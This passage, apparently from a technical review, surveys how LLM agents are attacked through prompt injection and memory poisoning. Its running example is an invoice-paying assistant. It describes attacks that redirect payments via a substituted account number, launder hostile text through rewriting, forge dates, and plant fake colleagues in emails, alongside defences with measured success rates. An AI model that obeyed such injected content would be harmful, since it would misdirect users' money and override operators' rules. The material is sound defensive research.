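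A larger omission matters more for the invoice. Most of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent call a tool it shouldn't. Yu and colleagues say their own method would miss an attack on a call the agent should make. In their example, a user asks the agent to pay a doctor, and the agent looks up the doctor's email address and finds the attacker's instead. The address has the right format and the user did ask to pay the doctor, so neither step of their method would catch the attack.

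*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in which the agent pays the right colleague half of a restaurant bill, but the amount is wrong because a false correction changed the total. The benchmark *On Task, Off Track* (October 2026) includes attacks that keep the right tool and change a single argument, such as the amount or the recipient. The replacement must be a value already in the task or the agent's history, so a harness that checked only whether the value had appeared before would approve it.

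### How much a field can carry

The room that a field gives an attacker can be calculated. If a field accepts N different values, it can carry at most

log₂ N bits

A yes-or-no field carries 1 bit, and a field with four permitted values carries 2. A ten-digit account number has 10¹⁰ possible values, or about 33 bits. A 200-character text field that allows the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard can carry about 1,314 bits. Ordinary English text of that length carries far fewer, but 200 characters is still plenty for a complete instruction with an account number in it.

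Costa and colleagues use this idea to rank types. A policy might let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence an important action, because that limits the email's influence to 1 bit, but refuse a text answer from the same email. They also propose constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema as the model writes. This closes the gap in AgentSys's gate, since the wrong type can never appear, but they left this part out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

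Several small fields can together carry a longer message. A list of fifty numbers from 1 to 26 can spell out fifty letters, which is why Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists. A whole number with no maximum can also encode a message in principle, although a model would have to decode the message before obeying it. Every number should have a range anyway, because a range also limits the damage from ordinary mistakes.

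But capacity only measures whether an instruction would fit, and a value can do harm without containing one. The account number's 33 bits are far too few for a persuasive sentence, but the attacker doesn't need one, because the user has already told the agent to pay and the number determines where the money goes. If a field records whether the user approved the payment, a single bit is enough. A 200-character note that appears only on the user's screen, however, may have no effect on the agent.

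Text fields need controls because their contents can change what the agent is trying to do, and typed fields solve most of this problem. Types do very little to protect fields that feed an action, which also need controls because their values can change the result even when the agent does exactly what it should.

### Which fields of the invoice need a check

The simplest way to find the dangerous fields is to assume the attacker controls each one and has picked the worst value its type allows. If the company could accept the result, restricting the type is enough protection. If not, the value has to come from a source the attacker can't write to, or match a value from such a source.

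The table applies this to the earlier record, with two changes. The account field now holds a full ten-digit number, because a bank can't make a payment with only the last four digits. The amount now has a maximum of £10,000.

| Field | Capacity | Worst permitted value | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoice_id | 22.7 bits | A different invoice, perhaps one already paid | The user's request |
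| amount_pence | 19.9 bits | An overpayment of up to £10,000 | The amount the user saw and approved |
| due_date, within one year | 8.5 bits | Payment too early or too late | Nothing beyond a sensible range |
| account | 33.2 bits | The whole payment goes to the thief | Accounts already paid, or a new approval |
| delivery | 1.6 bits | Payment for paper that never arrived | The company's own delivery record |
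| amount_approved | 1 bit | A payment the user never approved | The harness's record of the user's action |
| ask_before_new_account | 1 bit | The user's rule is switched off | The user's own setting |

Six of the seven fields need a trusted source, including the two with the smallest capacity in the table. The due date does not, because a wrong one costs at most a late fee or some interest.

Several of the checks need no comparison, because outside text doesn't need to fill those fields. The user supplied the invoice number, the approval and the rule about new accounts, so the harness can copy them from the user's actions and ignore any value that a worker returns. The delivery status can come from the company's delivery system. The agent only has to read the amount, the date and the account from a document that somebody else wrote.

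The approval field, amount_approved, records that the user approved an amount, but not which one. If a later tool result changed amount_pence from 184000 to 984000, amount_approved would still be true, and type checking wouldn't catch the problem. The harness should store the approved figure, £1,840, and let ordinary code compare it with the payment. The same applies to the account. If the approval screen showed only the amount, the user has not approved the account or anything else about the payment.

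Whether the account field can be protected depends on how the false number arrives. In the original attack, it comes from the supplier's web page. A rule that only the invoice file may fill the account field stops that attack, because the harness ignores any account number from the page. The rule fails if the thief emails a convincing forged invoice, since 9035 then comes from the right kind of document, in the right place and format. Inspecting the invoice cannot show whether the account is the supplier's, just as no summariser could tell from the text which account was the thief's.

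The list of accounts already paid, which also guards against a lost rule, does stop it. With the list, the agent can no longer choose freely among ten billion numbers. If the company has paid Tarn Paper at two accounts, the agent chooses between those two, which is 1 bit of information, and neither account belongs to the thief. Jacob and colleagues did the same with their bug-fixing agent, which receives a file's position in a known list instead of a file name that an attacker could invent.

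The drawback is that the harness also holds up a legitimate payment when the supplier really does change banks. The check ensures that a person decides with the full account number on the screen, and that the agent can't decide for them based on something it read. The check can't determine who owns the account, so the user should call the supplier on a phone number the company already had before approving the payment.

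The check also depends on who can edit the list of known accounts. If the harness adds every account the agent pays, including ones the user never looked at, a single mistaken payment to the thief's account, 9035, would put it on the list, and every later payment to it would pass. New entries should therefore come only from the user's approvals.

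## Deciding what may enter memory and what authority it has

A list of known accounts protects the invoice assistant only if the harness controls who can add to it. Everything in long-term memory needs the same control. A record with well-defined fields is still unsafe if a stranger's web page can fill them, or if the agent gives an entry more weight than the operator's rules. The harness therefore has to control who may write to memory, what source label each entry keeps, when the user must confirm an entry, when it expires, and what it may change.

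### Who may write

Xu and colleagues describe three common routes into memory. An agent can save a preference with a dedicated tool, and the harness can summarise a session automatically or cache material the agent has looked up. The strictest control would accept preferences only from the user's own messages. But an office assistant that remembered nothing from emails would miss meetings rescheduled by email, so developers usually let outside text in and sometimes filter it.

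*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested such a filter against hostile emails and calendar invitations. One email introduces a new "colleague" in charge of records and politely asks the reader to include that person on client correspondence. Without a defence, five memory systems running on four models stored the hostile content about 98% of the time. The average activation rate, meaning how often the content then changed what the agent did, was about 60%.

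Their defence, AM-Sentry, has a model judge each entry before the harness saves it, under one of three policies:

- The lenient policy asks only whether the entry will be useful.
- The middle policy scores the entry's source, reliability, type and usefulness, and puts the scores into two formulas.
- The strict policy uses a seven-point checklist and rejects anything that looks likely to change the agent's behaviour harmfully. A second model then looks for signs that the entry hijacked the first.

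An optional screen checks entries again when the agent retrieves them.

The middle policy rejects an entry if its vulnerability score is 0.6 or more, where

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The type score runs from 1.0 for an instruction to 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score runs from 1.0 for the user to 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 for an unknown source. If the judge treated the thief's account number as contact information from an untrusted email, it would score 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. A false fact scores 0 whatever its source, and even a workflow rule from an untrusted sender passes, with a score of 0.56. The usefulness formula doesn't make up for this, because an entry that seems essential passes even with the lowest reliability score. This probably helps explain why the middle policy still admitted at least 70% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and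 Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The strict policy admitted an average of 15% with those two models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that struggled with the checklist. With the retrieval screen added, the average rate for the whole attack was below 12% for the three stronger models and 20% for Llama.

The defence made the agents only slightly less useful. Torres and colleagues tested the agents on a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. With A-Mem, the memory system they report in most detail, answer accuracy fell by at most 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale for most models, and the agent called the right tool about as often as before. The performance of ExpeL, which stores past action plans instead of facts, fell more as the policies became stricter.

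The security figures are less certain than the utility figures because the attackers didn't know about the defence. Torres and colleagues also chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. Wording alone can make a large difference to what a filter catches. When they used GPT-5.4-mini as a prompt-injection detector, it caught 85% of the attacks phrased as orders and 6% of the polite ones.

The security company Forcepoint has proposed a simpler filter based on points. As described by Faizan, in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, it considers the reputation of the source and then adds to an entry's risk score:

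- 30 points for wording such as "from now on";
- 30 for a contact or vendor the organisation hasn't encountered before;
- 40 for contradicting an existing memory;
- 20 for a sensitive subject such as payment details.

The harness rejects or quarantines high-scoring entries, asks the user about them, or marks them as untrusted. Checking for contradictions is a good idea because it compares the entry with what the organisation already knows instead of judging its tone. If memory already listed Tarn Paper's account as ending in 4471, a note giving the ending as 9035 would get 40 points for the conflict and 20 for the subject, however polite its wording.

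This is a vendor's proposal, and Forcepoint reports no detection or false-alarm rate. Its demonstration program handles one invented web page and uses different rules from the proposal's. In the program, an entry gets 25 points if the user hasn't confirmed it and another 25 if it contains a word such as "booking" or "contact", and the agent won't use anything that scores 50. It therefore wouldn't use an unconfirmed note that the user has a booking on Friday.

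In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) measured the trade-off for a more capable scorer, a model that rated each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness. Louck varied the score at which the harness blocked a memory. The hostile memories had been disguised, for example by having the agent restate them in its own words.

| Blocking threshold | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
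|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 18.5% | 85.2% |
| 75 | 25.9% | 100% |

No threshold stopped the attacks without also blocking most of the legitimate work. The test covered only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate cases, but summarisers also struggle to distinguish genuine records from forgeries that read like them.

### Source labels that survive rewriting

The alternative is to judge an entry by where it came from. This fails if the label showing its source is lost when the agent rewrites the text. For example, when an agent reads a web page and saves a note about it, the harness may trust the note as the agent's own work. Louck calls this laundering and tested two other forms of it, one in which a trusted tool repeats the attacker's text and one in which the attacker plants several copies so that they seem to confirm each other.

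Louck's design assigns a trust label based on the channel that delivered the text, such as the user's prompt or a web page, and never on its content. The harness keeps the label in a separate record, so rewriting the entry doesn't change the label. Anything derived from an untrusted source is also untrusted. Before a payment or other consequential action, ordinary code checks whether the key value, such as the account number, came from an untrusted entry.

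These are the attack success rates across eight models:

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Score the content | 0% | 68% |
| Trace the entry's origins afterwards | 0% | 47% |
| Fix the label on arrival | 0% | 0% |

Scoring the content did nothing against laundered attacks. The zeros in the last row mainly confirm that the code works as intended, because it refuses any such action by design. The guarantee depends on correct labels, which are hard to maintain once a model combines sources. A harness can't see which sentences in the context a model drew on when it wrote a note. The cautious solution is to mark the note as untrusted if the context contained anything untrusted, but then a single web page would make a note untrusted even if it only records what the user said.

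A label inside the text of an entry is no evidence that the entry can be trusted, because an attacker can write the same label. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) includes, for comparison, a gate that accepts a risky memory if it contains a phrase such as "user-confirmed".

### When the user must confirm

Some outside information should lead to action, since suppliers do change their bank details. Louck allows action on a value if two independent trusted sources support it, such as an internal register and a confirmation from the bank. Otherwise the user has to approve it. Without the trusted-source route, attacks still failed, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

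The approval covers one action, works once, and specifies the tool, the value and the amount. The drawback is that asking for approval interrupts the user. Louck reports that the defence allowed 100% of legitimate actions, but this figure covers only actions that trusted sources supported. Every legitimate action that relied on an untrusted source alone needed the user's approval.

Users can also confirm an entry before it enters memory. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for memory systems in which a new entry can wait for review. The reviewer sees how the entry would change the existing memory, and the agent can't retrieve it until the reviewer accepts it. The paper doesn't measure how often reviewers would catch a hostile entry. A reviewer who sees only that Tarn Paper's account ends in 9035 has little reason to object, so the screen should also show that the number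 came from a web page and conflicts with the last invoice.

Users who had to review every entry would soon click "accept" out of habit. As an optional remedy, Munirathinam suggests approving an entry automatically once the reviewer has consistently approved others like it, but a hostile entry that looks routine would then skip review. A harness could instead ask only about sensitive subjects and contradictions, two of the signals in Forcepoint's score. The user would then see fewer questions but still review any change to payment details.

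### When an entry expires

Some memory entries are meant to apply only for a limited time. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who plants a payment instruction in a supplier's document, presented as a procedure valid until June 30. The agent saves the procedure but not the date, so on July 13 it sends a payment to an obsolete account. Storing the expiry date in its own field would prevent the July payment, provided that the system checks the date before paying.

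That check is often missing. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems, several of which mark an old fact as invalid but keep it for the record. The researchers stored a revoked company policy beside its replacement and asked a question that depended on which one was in force. Graphiti returned the revoked policy by default, and so did Mem0 with its usual filter switched off. Both ranked it above the current policy every time. In 43.1% of 1,620 trials across nine models, agents then took the action that the current policy prohibited.

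The memory system recorded which policy was out of date, but the agent received only the text of the two policies. Telling the agent to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the text didn't show which policy had been superseded. When ordinary code removed revoked entries before the agent received them, the rate fell to zero. A source label wouldn't have helped, because both policies came from the organisation.

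The filter works only if the entry has been marked. When Shen and colleagues gave the systems ordinary text saying that one policy had replaced another, three of them never recorded the change. Graphiti recorded it in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six. A harness that needs dependable expiry should therefore ask for the expiry date when it saves an entry, rather than rely on a model to find the date in the text.

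### What an entry may change

Even a correctly labelled entry can do damage if the agent lets it override the operator's rules. Xu and colleagues tested a defence against this in MemFlow, where a stored preference makes the agent choose a "risky" tool over a "safe" one. They stored the operator's rules separately from the user's preferences and assumed that the attacker could write only to the preference store. They then instructed the agent to give the rules priority and ignore any preference that conflicted with them.

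The table shows the attack success rate for each arrangement, with 36 tools from LangChain and 36 from LlamaIndex, another toolkit for building agents.

| Toolkit | Model | One store | Separate stores | Separate stores and stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| LangChain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
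| LlamaIndex | GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Separating rules from preferences usually did little on its own, because both still ended up in the same context and the model had to choose between them. Stating which had priority helped much more, but only when the model followed that instruction, which Gemini on LlamaIndex never did. Claude resisted the attack in 35 of 36 cases on LangChain but only 15 of 36 on LlamaIndex, so a good result for a model on one toolkit doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Xu and colleagues found that in most of the failures, the agent had both the rule and the preference in its context and followed the preference.

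They report only attack success for this defence, so it is unclear whether the agents still followed legitimate preferences.

A harness can limit in code what each kind of entry may affect, instead of relying on the model. If the operator prohibits a tool, the harness can remove it from the agent's list so that no stored preference can restore it. The invoice assistant's memory could set the tone of its emails and the folder for receipts, but payment accounts could come only from the list of known accounts.

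This is harder for answers than for actions. Louck's design stops an untrusted entry from triggering a payment, but the agent may still repeat the entry to the user, with its source shown. A user who believes it could then make the payment by hand.

### Removing a hostile entry

Telling the agent that it made a mistake doesn't repair its memory. In another MemFlow test, after the agent used a risky tool, the user said that they wanted the safe ones. The correction failed in every case, with all three models and both toolkits, because the hostile preference was still in memory and came back with later tasks. In the example Xu and colleagues publish, the user doesn't ask the agent to change its memory, so the test doesn't show that a request to delete the preference would fail.

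Deleting a hostile entry can work well when it alone is responsible. In *MemPoison* (2026), removing the hostile entry from what the agent retrieved reduced the poisoned behaviour to below 3% in every group of attacks.

Agents are less reliable when they have to find the entry themselves. MemSecBench poisons an agent's memory, then gives it a general clean-up prompt that doesn't identify the hostile entry. Across 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model, agents removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but did so while keeping all the legitimate memories they needed in only 56.1%.

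The harness made a large difference to these results. With GPT-5.5 and A-Mem, OpenClaw succeeded on both counts in 93.3% of cases and Hermes in 24.0%. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

Hostile content also spreads to other entries, as it did in MemoryDojo when agents obeyed it. In an example from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent stored the same wrong conclusion as a raw observation, a statement based on it and a short answer. Recovering the right answer required deleting all three entries and having the agent redo the affected steps to produce correct replacements.

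To find the copies, the harness needs a record of what each entry was based on. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) describes a system, MemLineage, that signs each entry and keeps a graph of these links, and another, MemTX, that repairs derived entries when the agent retracts a belief. Suppose the invoice assistant saved the false account number in December and used it in January. With links, its memory might look like this:

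| Entry | Based on | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tarn Paper's account ends in 9035 | Supplier's web page | Remove |
| 2. Supplier overview, listing 9035 for Tarn Paper | Entry 1 and past invoices | Rebuild from the invoices |
| 3. January invoice paid to 9035 | Entry 2 and the bank's confirmation | Keep, marked as a mistaken payment |
| 4. File receipts by month | User's message | Keep |

The harness can follow the links from the web page to the first three entries and leave the fourth alone. It can't delete all three, because entry 3 is true and the company needs it to try to recover the money. The list of known accounts also needs checking, in case the January payment put 9035 on it.

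*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends recording the links and quarantining the entries before deleting anything, so that the repair preserves evidence of how the attack happened. The survey also warns that summaries, search indexes, caches and saved skills can all carry an entry's influence after the entry itself is deleted. The harness should therefore repeat the task that went wrong and check that the agent now does it correctly.

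Munirathinam compared seven ways of cleaning a memory that contained 30 hostile entries. Each method's score combined how much hostile content it removed, how much useful content it kept and whether the attack returned, so both doing nothing and deleting everything scored zero. Removing every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036.

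In that test, source labels failed completely only against hostile instructions inside otherwise legitimate entries from trusted sources. No automatic method removed these instructions without also deleting the genuine information around them, so Munirathinam's tool quarantines suspected entries for a person to review.

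## Outdated facts and lost details in shortened records

An agent can act on wrong information even when nobody has attacked it. A customer's old address may stay in the record beside the new one, or a summary may keep an instruction that the user has since changed. This outdated text was once correct and came from a genuine source, so neither a filter for hostile text nor a source label will catch it.

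Suppose that on 8 December the user approves the £1,840 payment to Tarn Paper, and the agent schedules it for the due date, 12 December. On 10 December the user finds that some of the paper is damp and withdraws the approval. A full transcript now contains both messages, and the agent has to notice that the second cancels the first. If the harness compacted the history on 9 December, the approval is already in a summary. The next summary might repeat that the user approved the amount and record the withdrawal only as a complaint about damp paper. With structured state, the agent will pay if the harness sets amount_approved to true when the user clicks a button but has no way to set it back.

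### Old values beside new ones

A model may answer with an outdated fact even when the current one is also in its context. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models four numbered statements and a question, and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones. When the context held the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. After the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 correctly and Qwen3-14B answered 65. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated value.

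The test may exaggerate the problem because many of the outdated statements matched real-world knowledge (for example, that Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*), while the updates were invented. A model has no such prior knowledge about a payment approval.

Long-term memory can also return the old value without the new one. *SAGE* (2026) examined 39 errors on questions about updated facts. In 36 of them, the memory held the relevant entries, but they were not among the ten it retrieved. One question was about a person's latest health status. The memory returned an old report of excellent health but not the newer report of poor health.

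A memory system also cannot reliably detect updates by looking for similar text. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) points out that no similarity threshold can distinguish a restatement of a fact from a contradiction. Two notes giving Tarn Paper's account as 4471 and 9035 contradict each other but are almost identical in wording. *STALE* (2026) tests updates that never mention the old fact. For example, if the user mentions that the company has moved to Leeds, the saved delivery address is probably wrong.

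### The evolving-state experiment

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 234 simulated conversations in which facts change over many sessions. In one, the user sets a rule for quarterly bonuses: anything under $1,900 stays in the checking account, and anything over $6,200 goes towards a retirement account. A bonus of $7,017 arrives, and the user talks at length about the retirement contribution. The user mentions the next bonus, $1,517, only in passing, then asks whether to make the retirement contribution again. The right answer is no, because the latest bonus is under $1,900. The benchmark counts outdated answers separately from other mistakes.

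The researchers also built a memory system, StateMem. A model reads each message and writes small records called state units, which include a source and links to other units they depend on. When new information replaces a unit, the system marks the old one as superseded and withholds it from the agent. Ordinary code then flags any unit that depended on it for rechecking. The agent answers from the remaining units, without the transcript. These are the shares of questions answered correctly:

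| Record used | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| State units, none marked as superseded | 17.4% | 15.5% |
| State units, superseded ones withheld | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Full StateMem | 36.3% | 23.3% |

Turning the history into units did little by itself. With DeepSeek, the largest gain came from withholding the outdated ones.

The full transcript scored so low partly because Fan and colleagues mostly kept conversations in which a weaker model with the full transcript usually gave the outdated answer. On LongMemEval, a more general memory benchmark, DeepSeek scored 65.6% with StateMem and 66.6% with the full transcript.

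A second experiment has a better control. The agent receives the full transcript and whatever a separate memory system retrieves, and writes up to 250 words of notes before answering. The control notes are a plain summary of the relevant information. The structured notes list each change in order, with its turn number, and end with the current value. Both conditions use one model call, the same context and the same word limit. The table shows accuracy on 60 questions for three of the six memory systems.

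| Memory system | Model | System alone | Plain notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Qwen | 25.0% | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| Mem0 | DeepSeek | 28.3% | 56.7% | 71.7% |
| A-Mem | Qwen | 23.3% | 35.0% | 56.7% |
| A-Mem | DeepSeek | 33.3% | 51.7% | 75.0% |
| Keyword search | Qwen | 20.0% | 31.7% | 56.7% |
| Keyword search | DeepSeek | 21.7% | 48.3% | 70.0% |

Across all six systems and both models, structured notes beat plain notes by 15.0 to 31.7 points. The comparison with the system alone is less informative because agents in that condition saw only the retrieved text, not the transcript.

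Fan and colleagues attribute the gain of 15 to 32 points over plain notes to structure, but the two conditions differed in other ways too. Only the structured condition gave the agent four rules for settling conflicts, including replacing earlier information with later information and recalculating totals instead of repeating them. The benchmark's questions test for exactly the mistakes these rules are meant to prevent. The structured condition also produced about 180 more tokens per answer, despite the shared word limit. The gain therefore reflects the combined effect of structure, rules and extra writing. On LongMemEval, the gain was 12 to 25 points with Qwen but ranged from −5 to +5 with DeepSeek.

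Since both conditions included the full transcript, this experiment doesn't show that a structured record can replace the transcript. When Qwen had only StateMem's stored units, it answered 28.3% of the same questions correctly, about half its score with structured notes and the transcript. Fan and colleagues also tried a 250-word summary written without knowledge of the question. It did worse than the memory systems alone and led to outdated answers more often than any other condition. Compaction summaries have the same limitation, because the model writes them before it knows what the user will ask next.

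The results suggest that an agent that explicitly tracks changes is more likely to notice a withdrawn approval. They don't measure resistance to attack, since none of the conversations contains a hostile update. The models were also fairly small and ran with reasoning turned off.

### Fields that show what is current

A record can make outdated information visible by storing four things for each fact: its current value, its earlier values, the time of the last change, and the source of that change. After the user withdraws the approval, the assistant's record might look like this:

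| Fact | Current value | Earlier value | Changed | Source of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for TP-2207 | Withdrawn | £1,840 approved | 10 December | User |
| Payment of TP-2207 | On hold, needs recheck | Scheduled for 12 December | 10 December | Harness, because the approval changed |
| Tarn Paper's account | Ending 4471 | None | No change | List of known accounts |

Keeping the earlier value makes it possible to tell whether the user withdrew approval or never gave it, which a true-or-false field can't do. *PACMI* (2026) notes that an outdated memory may still be valid as a historical record, and the company may later need to know who approved what.

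The model usually doesn't need to see the earlier values, though. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), dated and versioned records led to 72 correct answers out of 81, compared with 79 for history written as ordinary prose. The versioned records did worse because they showed the model superseded values. Shen and colleagues likewise found that agents stopped following revoked policies once ordinary code removed them. The harness should therefore store the earlier values but normally include only the current ones in the context.

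The second row of the table depends on a link between the payment and its approval, and such links can cause false alarms. StateMem did slightly better with DeepSeek when the researchers switched off the step that follows links (37.3% compared with 36.3%), because that step sometimes flagged values that were still correct. A changed approval should therefore put the payment on hold and trigger a check, without deleting anything.

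The simplest update rule is that the newest value wins. *MemTxn* (2026) writes it as

current value = arg max ν(q), for q in C

where C is the set of conflicting values for one fact and ν(q) is the version number of value q. The rule handles the withdrawn approval correctly, since the withdrawal came after the approval. But *MemTxn* is explicit that the rule applies chronology and does not establish truth.

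### When an attacker supplies the latest value

Under a newest-wins rule, an attacker can replace a true fact just by writing a false one later. Tarn Paper's real account number is already in the record when the assistant reads the web page with the false one, so the system treats the false number as current. It may then withhold the real number from the agent as outdated. *ER-MIA* (2026), a study of attacks on long-term memory, explains that this order is typical because an attacker who knows what a past conversation contained can contradict it, but can't predict what future ones will contain.

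StateMem's instructions tell the model that a tool result may replace something the user said. In their example, a customer claims gold membership but the airline's records show silver. The rule makes sense for the airline's own database, but a web page is also a tool result, so injected text on a page could replace what the user said.

The benchmark includes questions where a later remark should not change the answer. Agents with structured notes answered 85% to 92% of these correctly, so they didn't simply adopt the latest value. But each rate comes from 13 questions, and none of the remarks were written to deceive the agent.

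*LatticeMind* (2026) compares the evidence for each value as well as its date, and keeps the losing value with a label of "contested" or "superseded". *MoM* (2026) tested the benefit of recording a conflict instead of settling it immediately. Two reports gave different locations for an object, with no sign of which was newer or more reliable, and a later check settled the matter. A memory that recorded both locations as a conflict flagged it every time and gave the right answer after the check in 97.9% of 140 cases. A memory that kept only the latest report never flagged the conflict. One that stored both reports as plain text usually revealed the conflict, but gave the right answer after the check only 57.1% of the time.

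For an agent that can be attacked, the harness could combine these ideas with a limit on who may change each fact:

1. The harness, not the model, records the source of the new value and when it arrived.
2. If that source has authority over the fact and the value is newer, it becomes current. The harness keeps the old value as history.
3. If the source lacks that authority, the current value stays. The harness records the new value as contested and holds any action that depends on the fact until someone with authority settles it.
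4. After any change, the harness flags the facts and scheduled actions that depend on the old value.

Under this rule, the account number from the web page would be treated as contested, and the user's withdrawal would take effect immediately. A claim on a web page that the user had approved the payment again would have no effect. A stranger could still delay a payment by raising false conflicts, but could not redirect it.

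Attackers can forge dates as well as values. If the harness uses the date written in the text, an attacker can give a false account number a date in 2030, and the harness will treat it as current for years. Arrival time is harder to forge, but if the harness uses that instead, an agent that opens a month-old email today will treat old information as new. The harness should store both times and rely on the written date only when it comes from a source with authority over the fact.

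### What shortening costs in ordinary work

An agent must still be able to do its job after its history is shortened. Salle and colleagues found that compaction did little damage on long coding and research tasks. They tested starting points for compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same throughout, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its history many times per run at the lowest setting. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 with early compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers.

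They argue that such benchmarks hide most of what compaction loses, because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its work in files. A user's instructions about how to work may exist only in the conversation, and summaries often drop them.

Other studies used harsher compaction and found much larger losses. For *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, had one of 12 models shorten the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the same agent continue. The agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12.

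Not all of that loss is necessarily due to missing information. The agent could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed, and even an agent with its full history might sometimes need more. The coding histories that the models shortened also averaged only about 2,300 to 5,500 tokens, depending on the stopping point, which is far below the length at which most harnesses start compaction. Still, the results show where the important information was:

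| Point of compaction | Web search tasks completed | Coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

Late compaction hurt search most because the evidence the agent had gathered existed only in its context. In coding, much of the progress was already in the files, and an agent that continued from those files at the 75% point, with no history or summary, completed 71.9% of the tasks.

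Chen and colleagues found that when agents failed, omissions in the summary often occurred alongside repeated work. Other summaries presented a tentative finding as settled, which was more common when the agent stopped too early. The invoice assistant could make the same mistake if a summary changed "the user is considering whether to pay" to "the user has agreed to pay".

Repeated compaction can also make an agent erratic even when no information is permanently lost. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, used AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps in which an agent can look up almost anything again. They limited the context to 4,096 tokens, far below normal, and ran each of 168 tasks twice.

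| Record given to the agent | MiniMax-M3, average | MiniMax-M3, solved both times | Kimi-K2.7-Code, average | Kimi-K2.7-Code, solved both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 73.8% |
| Recent messages only | 63.7% | 53.0% | 58.3% | 47.0% |
| Summary, OpenClaw's prompt | 71.4% | 59.5% | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Summary, improved prompt | 77.1% | 67.3% | 84.5% | 79.2% |

To find out what changed, the researchers resumed the agent from the same point in a task with and without compaction. After compaction, its next action was about 11 percentage points more likely to fail, and it repeated more of its earlier calls. Recent events also influenced its next action less when they were summarised than when the agent had them word for word. In a separate test at an even tighter limit, agents with a summary often failed to recognise that they had finished.

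An agent that handles money could pay an invoice twice if it repeats a completed step. The harness should therefore keep its own list of completed payments and block a second payment for TP-2207, whatever the summary contains.

The last row of the table suggests that much of this damage is avoidable. The researchers developed the improved prompt with MiniMax-M3 by comparing how agents behaved after different summaries. The prompt worked even better with Kimi, which slightly outperformed its full-history result. But the evidence covers only one benchmark.

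### Plans that the summariser adds

A summary can also contain things that never happened. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. To write these, the model has to interpret the task again, and the agent that reads the summary can't tell the interpretation from the record of what happened.

In one AppWorld task, the user asked the agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary shortened this to sending the list of titles, and the agent sent every title it had, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Min and Chen examined 35 failed runs with OpenClaw's compaction prompt. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure followed a specific entry in the summary. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in any tool result and three contradicted one.

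They also report that 67.7% of the to-do items in these summaries had no source, compared with 3.4% of exact identifiers such as names and numbers. The first figure overstates the problem because the check accepted only tool results and earlier summaries as sources, so a to-do item that correctly restated the user's request could count as unsupported.

Removing unsupported entries made the agents more reliable. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 64.3% to 73.2%. But this filter checks where an entry came from, not whether it is correct. Unsupported entries were correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% compared with 92.2%).

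The same filter could backfire as a defence against injection. A sentence on a hostile web page is part of a tool result, so a summary entry that repeats it has a source and is kept. An entry recording that the user withdrew an approval in a later message might count as having no source and be removed. Min and Chen acknowledge that the filter would need to treat earlier user messages as sources in longer conversations, which they did not test.

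### When keeping the original text helps

A harness can prevent permanent loss by storing the full history when it shortens the context, but the agent benefits only if something prompts it to look there. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On PaperBench, this made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. That drop may not be reliable because each model had only a few runs, but there was no sign of a benefit.

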